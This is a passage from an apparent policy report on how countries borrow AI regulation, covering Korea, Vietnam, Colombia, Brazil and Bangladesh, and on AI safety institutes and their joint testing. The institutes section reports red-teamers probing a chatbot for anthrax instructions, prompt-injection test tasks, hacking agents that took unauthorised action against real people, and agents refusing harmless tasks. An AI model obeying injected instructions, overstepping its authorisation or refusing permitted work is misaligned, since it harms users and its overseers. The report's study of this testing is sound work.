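Every borrowed policy changes in translation, so Korea's and Vietnam's departures from the EU text are not in themselves evidence against their laws. A ministry will usually call its changes adaptation, while its critics will call them dilution. They could settle some of these arguments by choosing one harm the original rule was designed to prevent and comparing how the original law and the borrowed one handle it: who has to look for the problem, who can make the company fix it, and what the company loses by refusing. A change is adaptation if somebody in the borrowing country still does each of these jobs for the same people, even in a different office or under a different statute, and dilution if nobody does one of them any more.

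The hiring tool gives low scores to women who took time off to raise children, and its provider will have to check for this under the EU's high-risk duties. In Korea, an employer could have a manager carefully read the twenty applications that the tool recommends, and the recruitment company could conclude on that basis that the tool is not high-impact. The rejected women are not among those twenty, and even a manager who read every application might not notice the pattern. This change is dilution because no one has to look for the pattern. The ministry could reasonably answer that reviewing only the recommended applications isn't serious review, but its guidelines leave that judgement to the company.

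The absence of bans in the Korean Act is easier to defend. Another law, with much heavier penalties than the AI Basic Act, lets police act against people who make sexual deepfakes. Korea also bans election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. Leaving such bans out of the Act is an adaptation, since a country doesn't need to repeat in an AI law what its criminal law already forbids. The same defence does not work for software that reads employees' emotions at work, which the EU bans, unless Korea's privacy regulator decides to deal with it.

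Korea's fine is too small to pass the last question, because a large company loses almost nothing by refusing. The grace period, which gives companies a year of advice before the first fines, is sensible because they don't yet know the rules, and the EU has postponed its own high-risk duties for longer. It would become dilution if the government kept renewing it without issuing the notices that companies are waiting for. There is a good case for using California's figure as the frontier threshold, since the companies concerned already prepare safety documents for that state. The problem is the two vague conditions added to it, which the ministry could fix by saying which models it thinks are covered.

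Vietnam keeps more of the EU's mechanisms than Korea does, at least on paper. The provider has to assess a high-risk system, and the ministry is notified and carries out audits. The quality of those audits will depend on how many qualified staff the ministry has. But if a public authority used AI to rate citizens' behaviour, the kind of social scoring that the EU bans, the office responsible for stopping it would belong to the same government, and a journalist who exposed it might be accused of publishing anti-state content. In that case, no one would do the third job, imposing consequences for refusal.

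The bans on forged material go wrong in another way. In Europe, a label on a deepfake of a politician protects viewers from being fooled. A label in Vietnam does the same, but the wider ban also protects the politician, since the authorities can treat a picture as a threat to public order even when nobody mistakes it for real. The rule has become stronger, so "dilution" is the wrong word for this change. The test has to cover whether the same people are still protected, because the rule now serves somebody else.

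The test compares a borrowed rule only with the original as designed. The EU's high-risk procedure is still untried, so Korea may have removed a check that would have caught very little. The test also leaves out cost, and a country might reasonably accept weaker protection if the full version would drive small companies out of business. Its government should then defend that choice openly instead of calling it adaptation.

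Korea's revised guideline will be a good place to apply the test. If it requires companies to check a hiring tool for bias even when a manager makes the final decision, it will close the most serious gap in the high-impact track without a change to the Act.

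## Colombia, Brazil and Bangladesh: European rules without European regulators

Colombia, Brazil and Bangladesh have drafted AI rules that resemble the EU's, but they have much less institutional capacity to carry them out than South Korea had when its AI law took effect. South Korea already had an AI safety institute and a ministry that could run a help desk for companies. Colombia would give the work to its science ministry, Brazil would give it to a data protection authority that opened in 2020, and Bangladesh plans seven new bodies. Neither the Colombian nor the Brazilian bill had become law when lawyers and journalists reported on them in the second half of 2026.

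### Colombia's Bill 025

Colombia's Congress let two general AI bills lapse in about a year. The earlier one drew on the EU Act, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*. The science ministry wrote the other by merging more than thirteen proposals, and President Gustavo Petro asked Congress to treat it as urgent. The ministry's bill would have banned systems that secretly manipulate people or rate citizens' behaviour. Police could have used real-time facial recognition in public only in urgent cases and with a judge's permission. The bill would have classified software for hiring, state subsidies and criminal investigations as high-risk, while a customer-service chatbot would mainly have needed a notice.

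That bill lapsed on 19 June 2026 without a vote. In Colombia an ordinary bill lapses at the end of the legislative year unless it has passed a first debate in one of the chambers, as Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC, Edición No. 16* (2026) explains. The technology industry had asked Congress to drop the bill. Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, reports its argument that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those use AI. These figures only weakly support the industry's case, because if so few small companies use AI, few would have had duties under the bill, and Congress could have given those few simpler ones.

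A month later, members of Petro's party introduced Bill 025 in the House of Representatives. Adolfo Gómez, a lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), said the bill largely repeats the lapsed text but adds principles on local knowledge and free competition.

The Colombian lawyer Arias Rivera (2026) explains in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act* who would classify AI systems under the country's bill. Article 5 contains the risk categories and general criteria. The national AI authority could then list the high-risk uses and change the list later, if it gave reasons and consulted the public. Article 7 would make the science ministry that authority and let it issue binding recommendations on how risky a system is.

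Enforcement is less clear, because the bill leaves final measures against a company to whichever authority already has the legal power to take them. CMS describes a divided system in which the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce leads on data protection and accountability for algorithms, while other bodies make digital and AI policy. The science ministry could therefore classify a hiring tool as high-risk and then have to wait for another office to act.

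Arias Rivera worries that the ministry would have too much discretion over which systems get the heavier duties. The European Commission can also amend the EU's list, but only within criteria in the Act, and Parliament or the Council can block the change. A list that officials can update makes sense for AI. The choice of ministry is harder to defend, since a ministry whose main job is to promote research and innovation would have the same conflict of interest as Korea's.

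In early August, Bill 025 was waiting for a House committee to name the members who would present it for a first debate. Lozano listed it as still in progress on 4 October. If it doesn't pass that debate by June 2027, it will lapse, as the last bill did. Its prospects look poor, because Petro left office in August and another lawyer quoted by Semana expects that President Abelardo de la Espriella's government won't support the current text. Morrison Foerster lists three other AI bills, all introduced in the Senate in July.

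### A company that cannot inspect its model

Suppose a recruitment agency in Medellín has eight employees and pays an American company for access to a language model. The agency sends the model each job application to score out of 100. The lapsed bill classed hiring as high-risk, so the ministry would very likely put it on the new list. The agency would then have to assess the tool's risks and its impact on people, tell applicants about it, supervise it and monitor the results. But the agency has never seen the model's training data or the tests the American company ran before release.

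| Question for the assessment | What the agency can do | What it cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool mark people down for gaps in employment? | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in the gap, and compare the scores | Why the model does this |
| Did the training data include enough Colombian workers? | Ask the developer | What the data contained, if the developer won't say |
| Did anyone test the model on hiring in Spanish? | Read whatever the developer has published | Results that the developer keeps private |
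| Will next month's version behave the same way? | Repeat its own test | What the developer plans to change |

The agency can test the model despite its lack of access. It could run 400 pairs of invented applications through the model in an afternoon. If the applications with a gap scored nine points lower on average, the agency would know enough to change its instructions or stop using the tool. Arias Rivera argues that it makes little sense to require a small company to guarantee an explanation of a closed model. This is right, but it is reasonable to expect the agency to test the model's scores.

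The agency would learn much less from monitoring real applicants. Suppose 30 applicants in a year have a long gap in their employment but are otherwise as good as the rest, and the tool recommends one applicant in ten overall. A fair tool would recommend about three of the 30. If the agency's tool recommended one or none, the agency might suspect bias, but a fair tool would recommend that few about 18% of the time by chance. A regulator that collected results from a hundred such agencies would have 3,000 cases and could distinguish bias from chance.

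Bill 025 reaches foreign providers less clearly than the EU Act does, according to Arias Rivera, so more of the burden would fall on the agency. Its predecessor similarly placed duties to assess and reduce harm on the "implementers" of high-risk systems, according to Digital Policy Alert. An earlier version of the bill allowed the authorities to suspend a company's activities for up to 24 months, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Government of Colombia introduces a new bill to regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Such a suspension would probably close an agency with eight employees, while the American developer would lose one small customer.

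European law doesn't fully protect small companies either. The agency might become the provider under the EU Act by turning a general model into a hiring tool. But developers of general-purpose models already have to give documentation to companies in Europe that build products on those models, and Colombia could require developers to give its companies the same documents. Developers would have little reason to refuse, because they would have already written them. The documents would not show how the model treats Colombian applicants, so the agency would still need to run its own test.

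### Brazil's bill and its missing regulator

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would apply to the American developer. The version the Senate passed covers any AI system with effects in Brazil, wherever the company is based, according to *Brazil’s AI Act* by the law firm Barbieri Advogados. It is unclear whether Brazil could make a foreign company comply.

The bill also departs from the EU Act. Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had approved an earlier AI bill in 2021, which critics thought did too little to protect people's rights. In 2022 the Senate asked a commission of jurists to prepare a fuller one. Its bill took the EU Act as a main reference but added a chapter of rights for people affected by AI, including the right to an explanation of automated decisions and the right to have a human make decisions that significantly affect them. The EU Act deals mainly with companies' duties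 and leaves much of this to the GDPR.

Brazil's Senate weakened the bill before passing it in December 2024. The jurists' version had required assessments of AI's effects on employment and given workers a say in how employers govern AI. Senators cut back these protections after industry confederations lobbied against them. They also did not fully accept consumer groups' demand to treat credit scoring as high-risk, so a bank's loan software could face lighter requirements in Brazil than in the EU. This change is dilution unless Brazil's banking or consumer authorities check such software for discrimination.

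The Senate's text put the data protection authority, the ANPD, in charge of coordinating a national system of AI regulators. But in Brazil only the executive may propose laws that create administrative bodies or the spending to support them. This restriction is practical, because the government has to pay for and staff any body a law creates. A senator had introduced this bill, so a court could strike down the provisions on the regulator even if both chambers approved them. Senators could copy Europe's duties for companies by themselves, but they needed the government's help to create an authority to enforce them. In December 2025 the government sent Congress a second bill that sets up the system and names the ANPD as its coordinator, and the Chamber now has to combine the two.

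The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed a timetable with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy reporting on the bill. Ribeiro would publish his opinion on 19 May 2026 and the Chamber would vote on 27 May, but neither happened. The law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the repeated postponements to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and that year's elections. Deputies still had to settle the rules on credit scoring, workers and copyright, and whether a company should pay for harm that was not its fault. If they make significant changes, the bill has to return to the Senate.

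By 21 August the Chamber had not scheduled a vote. Barbieri Advogados had predicted in March that a bill that missed August would probably have to wait until 2027 because of the presidential election on 4 October.

Even after a vote, enforcement could take years. The ANPD issued its first notable sanction five years after Brazil passed its privacy law, and Barbieri Advogados infers that an AI law passed in 2026 might not be meaningfully enforced until 2030 or later. That may be too pessimistic, because the ANPD now exists and has acted against companies as large as Meta. But it still has few technical staff and would have to supervise AI in addition to handling privacy cases.

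### Seven bodies in Bangladesh and a funding gap in Rwanda

Bangladesh's national AI policy, released in early 2026, proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Chowdhury and Das (2026), two former Bangladeshi civil servants, doubt in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* that the government can find the staff for all this. New regulators in Bangladesh usually begin with officials on loan from other ministries. Chowdhury and Das expect one planned body, the National Data Governance Authority, to start with about a dozen officials, most with no background in machine learning.

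Chowdhury and Das give no figures for the other bodies. If all seven started with a dozen officials each, the government would need 84. If it had only a dozen in total, each body would get fewer than two. Chowdhury and Das count about 140 staff at the EU's AI Office. Bangladesh's main government databases also cannot exchange information, so an official investigating a welfare ministry's software might struggle even to collect the records the software used.

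Rwanda approved its AI policy in April 2023 and put the cost at $76.5 million over five years. As of 2023 it had raised $1.2 million, or 1.6% of that. The comparison is a little harsh, because the government had been looking for the money for less than nine months. The Responsible AI Office that the policy promised had still not opened by April 2026. Ghana had promised a similar office and Indonesia an ethics council, and neither existed by then.

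Rwanda has made more progress on what a regulator would need. Internet use rose from 26% of people in 2020 to 62% in 2024, and the country's policy concentrates on problems in health care, farming and rural services rather than covering everything. The documents Chowdhury and Das discuss from these four countries are policies and strategies, although their title refers to "AI laws". The failures are therefore less serious than they would be under a statute, since no company has spent money on assessments that nobody reads.

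### Why governments copy the form

The development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews offer an explanation of why governments announce bodies they cannot staff. In *Looking Like a State* (2013) and related work, they call the pattern isomorphic mimicry, by analogy with harmless snakes that predators avoid because they have the coloured bands of the venomous coral snake. A government can also benefit from looking more capable than it is. Aid agencies and investors can read a statute or an organisation chart, but they cannot easily tell whether an inspector knows what to ask. If they reward the documents, the government has less reason to pay for a competent inspector.

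Foreign advisers can add to this pressure without meaning to. GIZ, the German agency that supported Mexico's apprenticeships, and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, worked with Bangladesh, Ghana and Rwanda on their AI plans. They have real expertise and can help write a policy in a year or two, but training a regulator takes much longer.

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn against "premature load bearing", giving an institution work it is not yet strong enough to do. A dozen officials on loan might manage a public register of the AI systems that ministries use, and learn a good deal from it. If they had to judge impact assessments from every bank and telephone company, they would probably end up checking only that every box was filled in.

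Arias Rivera warns that Colombia risks "regulatory mimicry". The warning is fair, but it cannot be tested yet because the bill has not created anything. A new regulator and a fake one look much the same in their first year, but they become easier to tell apart once outsiders can count the posts the government has filled, the complaints the regulator has investigated and the powerful companies it has ordered to make changes.

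### Legal transplants and the study of 49 countries

Legal scholars have long disputed whether a rule can move between countries. Alan Watson, a historian of Roman law, argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that such borrowing is constant and is the main way law changes. Roman rules on contracts survived for centuries in societies very unlike Rome. Watson concluded that many rules are not closely tied to the society they come from, and that a country can borrow one successfully without knowing much about how it worked there.

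Pierre Legrand replied in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997) that a rule is more than its text. Lawyers and judges interpret the text through their own training and habits, so a country that copies it imports only "a meaningless form of words". Local lawyers then give those words a new meaning, and the result is a different rule.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as the rule. Human oversight is a duty in the EU Act but became a possible exemption in Korea. Legrand could say that the European rule never reached Korea, and Watson could say that it did and Korea changed it. Which of them is right hardly matters to a person wrongly rejected by the Medellín agency's tool, because she needs a rule that somebody enforces, whether or not it means the same thing in Brussels.

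In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared 49 countries, including Brazil and Colombia but not Bangladesh or Rwanda, to study how well borrowed law works in practice. They separated countries that had developed their own formal legal systems, such as England and France, from those that had received theirs from abroad. A receiving country counted as a receptive transplant if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, as Japan did with European codes, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did. The rest were unreceptive transplants.

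The researchers measured what they called legality by combining five ratings, most of them made for foreign investors. These covered the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break its contracts. Receptive transplants had more effective legal institutions than unreceptive ones. How a country received its law mattered more than whether the law came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian family. Countries with more effective institutions also tended to have higher incomes.

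This supports the view that borrowers should adapt what they borrow, but it is weaker evidence than a trial. The researchers had to judge from legal history which countries had adapted their law, which is hard to do without being influenced by how those countries turned out. In countries such as Australia, the effect of familiarity is also hard to separate from that of colonial settlement, which brought capital and schools as well as lawyers. They also studied whole legal systems received over generations, whereas Bill 025 is a single statute for a country that already has courts.

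Their two conditions still help in assessing an AI bill. Brazil does fairly well on both, because its jurists added a chapter of rights, the Chamber held twelve public hearings, and Brazilian lawyers already work with a privacy law modelled on Europe's. Colombia's case is mixed. Two universities have organised twelve sessions on AI regulation with more than 500 participants. In March 2026 they sent Congress article-by-article proposals on the previous bill in Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor's *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026). People in Colombia were therefore trying to adapt the law, but their proposals mostly addressed the original text, because legislators had published a revised version after the drafting session. The bill lapsed three months later.

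### Passing the law before building the regulator

Supporters of these bills can reply that a regulator rarely comes before the law it enforces. A finance ministry will not pay inspectors to check duties that do not exist, and few people will train for a job in an office with no powers. Brazil passed its privacy law in 2018, two years before its privacy authority opened, and the EU did much the same with the AI Act. If Brazil had waited for an experienced regulator, it might still not have a privacy law.

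Waiting also leaves people unprotected. Chowdhury and Das reject it despite their doubts about enforcement, because biased software already affects credit decisions and people use deepfakes to abuse women. Indonesia began using facial recognition for law enforcement in 2024 without a legal framework for it. A law can help in such cases even without a specialised regulator, if it gives people rights that ordinary courts will enforce, as Brazil's bill would. A man arrested because of a false match knows something has gone wrong and can sue. An applicant with a low score, like the rejected women in Colorado, depends much more on a regulator.

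This is a good argument for passing a law early, but it assumes that the money and staff will follow. In Rwanda and Ghana, the promised offices were still not open more than two years after the governments announced them. As Chowdhury and Das point out, an unenforced framework leads citizens to believe they are protected when they are not. It also penalises careful companies, which pay for assessments that their competitors skip. Even a budget may not be enough. The Kenyan government did hire its contract teachers, but their pupils seem to have gained very little.

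A parliament could reduce these risks by introducing duties in stages. The law could name the regulator, fund it, and start with bans and notices. Impact assessments could become compulsory once the regulator had hired, say, 30 people able to review them. A government that disliked the law might refuse to hire anyone, so the law would also need a date after which assessments became compulsory regardless of staffing.

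### Starting with fewer sectors

Critics of these plans mostly want governments to regulate less at first. Arias Rivera would begin with health, justice, security, surveillance and public services, and match each company's duties to its control over the technology. Chowdhury and Das suggest starting with two or three sectors and one well-funded regulator, plus linked government databases and training for civil servants. In the Colombian newspaper column *Regulación inteligente*, Viloria Núñez (2026) argues for better coordination and technical leadership while existing sector authorities keep their powers.

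Brazil's existing regulators have started regulating AI without waiting for Congress. Under a Federal Council of Medicine resolution that was due to take effect on 26 August 2026, doctors keep the final say over diagnosis and treatment, and an AI system may not give a patient a diagnosis directly. A hospital can tell quite easily whether it is following this rule. The telecoms regulator's version is a much vaguer list of eight principles, including fairness and transparency, and an operator could not tell from them what to change in its fraud-detection software.

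The ANPD is also supervising tests by three companies, which are working on security for AI agents, railway management and a medical assistant. That is very few, but the tests give the ANPD's staff a chance to learn how AI products work before they have to judge them under a new law.

| Approach | What it needs first | Main advantage | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full European-style law | Inspectors, standards and assessors for many industries | One set of rules for all high-risk uses | Most harms, if the government cannot staff it |
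| A few sectors under one new regulator | A small specialist staff and a secure budget | Staff can learn before they take on more | Harm in other sectors |
| Rules from existing regulators | Training for current staff | Inspectors and legal powers already exist | Uses that no regulator covers |
| Bans, notices and court claims | Working courts | Quick and cheap to introduce | Patterns that no individual can see |

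A country with few AI specialists would probably do best to start with existing regulators. A banking supervisor already knows the banks and can punish them, while a new AI regulator would have to build both knowledge and authority. This approach works less well for the police, whom sector regulators seldom supervise, and for companies like the recruitment agency in Medellín, which no medical council or banking supervisor would inspect.

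Another Colombian bill, Bill 125, could cover the agency. According to Morrison Foerster, it would regulate AI in recruitment, promotion, performance reviews and workplace monitoring, with requirements on transparency, discrimination and human oversight. It also deals with retraining workers affected by automation, which partly answers Lozano's complaint that the new proposals ignore people who lose their jobs. If Congress gave enforcement to labour inspectors, they would need training to test a hiring tool, and the agency still could not look inside the model. But the inspectors would have to learn about only a few kinds of software, and they could start with the paired-application test.

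## AI safety institutes: copying a testing body

A government can also borrow an organisation instead of a law. In November 2023 Britain founded an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. By July 2026 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, belonged to an international network with nine other members (AI Security Institute, 2026). A testing body looks easier to copy than the EU's AI Act because it needs no inspectors, standards or courts, though it does need models to test and people who know how to test them.

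### Who followed Britain

The United States announced its institute in the same week as Britain's, and Japan opened one in February 2024. Britain published no test results until May 2024, so both countries, like Colorado's legislators, were copying a plan. That month, governments meeting in Seoul announced the network. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records that Australia, South Korea, Italy, Germany and France promised to contribute. Germany and Italy now take part only through the EU.

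| Government | Start | Form | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Research organisation inside the science ministry | Tests models before release, by agreement with developers |
| United States | November 2023 | Part of NIST, the federal standards agency | Took no part in the third joint test |
| Japan | February 2024 | Office in a public IT agency | Translated the second joint test into ten languages |
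| EU | February 2024 | AI Office, part of the Commission | Can demand documents, restrict models and fine developers |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Existing university research centre | Has led all three joint tests, as Britain has |
| Canada | November 2024 | Government institute | No record of running models in a joint test |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state research institute | Has a legal basis in the AI Basic Act |
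| Kenya | In the network since November 2024 | Government institute | Has a permanent team but no recorded computing power of its own |
| France | January 2025 | Partnership of existing state bodies | No new agency |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Government institute | Used its national science agency's researchers in earlier joint tests |

The EU's AI Office is hardly a copy of the British institute. It grew out of the AI Act, and its legal powers set it apart. France and Singapore borrowed the institute's function and gave it to existing bodies, which is probably the cheapest way to start.

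The institutes' budgets differ widely. Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute, while Canada gave its institute C$50 million (roughly £28 million) over five years. The institutes do not publish staff numbers in a comparable way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many people from each institute are named as authors on the third joint test. Australia had 14, Singapore 12, Britain 11, Kenya four and Japan three. These counts are a rough guide to which institutes could spare people.

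Several of these bodies have dropped the word "safety". The British institute replaced it with "Security" in February 2025, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the network's new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The name may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. NIST (2026) stated that the American centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

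### What the testers do

Before a new model is released, its developer agrees to let the British institute's staff use it. They then look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they tried a custom algorithm.

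Such a test can show whether the model's safeguards hold against a determined user, or what the model could do without them. To test the model without safeguards, the institute sometimes has filters switched off. The developer can use the findings to fix weaknesses before release, and the institute also informs ministers and allied governments. The institute cannot license a model or stop its release.

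Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. They also note that it has attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than companies do. Many of its staff came from OpenAI and Google. A country with no large AI company nearby would find it much harder to hire such people.

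The tests themselves can be dangerous. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute gave AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks using software tools, a hacking challenge with access to the open internet. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's national cybersecurity agency helped the institute, and a new institute elsewhere might not have such help.

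### Seventeen days without access

The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

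Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get to test them. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited an 11 October Telegraph report that the US administration had reversed its request.

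Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the first newspaper report of the request and the report of its reversal, so the institute probably went without Anthropic's newest model for longer. Stan, citing Bloomberg, calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so one with less money and fewer connections is unlikely to be treated better.

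British politicians have considered legally requiring AI companies to cooperate instead of relying on their goodwill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access and of a "power to stop" as gaps.

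Such a power would help, but it would not have settled the September dispute. If the British government ordered Anthropic to hand over a model and the US government asked it not to, the company would have to refuse one of them, and its headquarters are in the United States. Britain's main threat would be to bar the product from its market. The EU can make the same threat with a much larger market, but Kenya's market is probably too small for it to work.

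### The third joint test

The network has published three joint tests. The third, in July 2025, was the largest, and Adan and colleagues had found no later one by October 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested AI agents. The participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States did not take part, although the testers used software that its institute had written.

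Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Most tasks came from public test sets, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on frauds such as phishing and impersonation. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved.

Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless but contained a trap. For example, an agent might open a file for its user and find a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group could go wrong without an attacker, as when a user asks an agent to post tweets from a file without noticing that one contains a password.

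| | Larger closed model | Smaller open model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 46% | 23% |
| Range across languages | 33% to 57% | 14% to 35% |
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |

These rates include failures in which the agent did no harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

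Small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference, because with 156 tasks, chance alone could move a pass rate by about seven or eight percentage points either way. The testers also ran each combination of model and language only once. Even the English baseline was slightly uncertain, since the larger model's pass rate was 57% in the Canadian team's analysis of Farsi and 60% in the French team's.

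A tester could easily misread the Farsi results. On sensitive information, the smaller model passed eight percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team examined what the agents had done and found that they were safer only because they often could not operate the translated tools or follow the attackers' hidden instructions in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves, so relying on an old, reassuring result could become dangerous.

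### What the testers learned about method

Two other AI models scored the agents' work, and then human reviewers who knew each language did the same. One automated scorer disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The automated scorers were usually too lenient. For example, one task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the scorers classed the request as harmless. But in Mandarin, both were stricter than the human reviewers.

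The humans sometimes disagreed with each other too. They argued over whether an agent could safely send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues conclude that testers should settle such cases before scoring.

Britain's institute led the part on hacking. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it ran two open models through 119 challenges, normally with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of test set affected the results more than any setting did. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. One model did worse when the testers made its answers more random. The statistical analysis and the report's closing list of findings differ on which model this was, so another institute should check the detailed results before copying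 the advice.

The number of attempts can greatly change a score. In the easier of the two test sets, one model solved 57% of the challenges on some attempts but not others, and the other model 49%. Suppose a model solves a challenge three times in ten. An institute that averages the attempts will record 30%, while one that counts any successful attempt will record a success. Both methods are sensible, but a government that received only the final scores might think the institutes had tested different models.

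Faulty test environments distorted the results too. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or lost connections, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one challenge, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The network has since acted on some of these lessons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran a follow-up test on how agents leak data during ordinary work. In July 2026 the network published a best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. If institutes follow it, their results should be easier to compare.

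### When another country can use the result

In one important respect, a test result is easier for another country to use than a law. A law depends on local courts and inspectors, but a company can sell the same model in London and Nairobi. If the British institute finds that a model can explain how to make anthrax, Kenya's government gains little by repeating the test, but it should check that the company sells the same version in Kenya with the same safeguards. A test with the filters off measures what the model can do, which may be more than a Kenyan customer could get it to do.

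Results about everyday use apply less well in other countries. A finding that an agent resists fraud in English is weak evidence that it does so in Kiswahili, and a British test would not necessarily cover the frauds common in Kenya. A test for weapons knowledge would not help the recruitment agency in Medellín, which needs to know how its tool scores Colombian applicants.

Test results are also useful only if someone can act on them. If Kenya's institute found that a new model wrote convincing phishing messages in Kiswahili, it could tell the developer and hope for a fix, while the EU's AI Office could restrict the model's sale in Europe. Even without a regulator, Kenya's government could take modest steps, such as refusing to buy the model for its ministries and warning banks about it, which would achieve more than a law that nobody enforces.

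### Pooling tests and depending on others

Small countries have good reason to pool their testing instead of each founding an institute. Separate teams would repeat many of the same tests, such as asking a model about anthrax, and few countries have ten people who could judge the answers. Giving an unreleased model to more institutes also creates more places from which someone could steal it. A shared programme could still use each country's knowledge of its language. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends developing the network and compares its work to the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. It also argues that cooperation would suit the companies, presumably because they would prefer one set of tests.

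The objection is that small members would depend on whoever runs the tests. Adan and colleagues examined the published records of all three joint tests and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's role grew from annotating Kiswahili answers in the second test to writing new tasks in the third, but there is no record of it running a model in either. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks, and Kenya did not set the scoring rules. Kiswahili was among the languages in which automated scoring was least reliable, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the scoring.

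Canada has no recorded model runs either, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues accept that Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles, and that an official report may omit some of what smaller participants did. Their evidence shows who did what more clearly than it shows why. They recommend that each participant lead one part of a test, get direct access to the models, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tools.

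A national institute would not remove the dependence, as Britain found in September. But a small country can test some models without anyone's permission, because their developers let anybody download them. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that the leading open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing language skills can also be fairly cheap. South African universities built and tested a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages using their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

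A reasonable compromise would be to rely on the larger institutes for tests on weapons and hacking, and to test local languages and frauds at home. Kenya already has four people with experience of a joint test, ten fraud tasks of its own and a set of Kiswahili tools. It would also need computing power and a clear right to reuse the shared material, but Adan and colleagues found no record of either.

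## Where AI regulation differs from schooling

AI products cross borders whether or not the laws that govern them do, and this changes what a government gains by borrowing such a law. Kenya's government can use the result of a British test of an AI model because companies sell the same model in both countries. School policy rarely works this way, because a mathematics lesson in Shanghai neither helps nor harms a pupil in Nairobi unless somebody in Kenya copies it.

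### Five countries and one shared danger

A country that teaches mathematics badly mostly harms its own pupils, but a disaster involving a frontier model, such as an engineered disease or an attack on banks' computers, could harm people in countries that had no part in training the model. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the speed and nature of a November 2026 attack on Britain's work and pensions department suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though the investigation was continuing. British rules for developers would give little protection against an attacker who used a model developed abroad.

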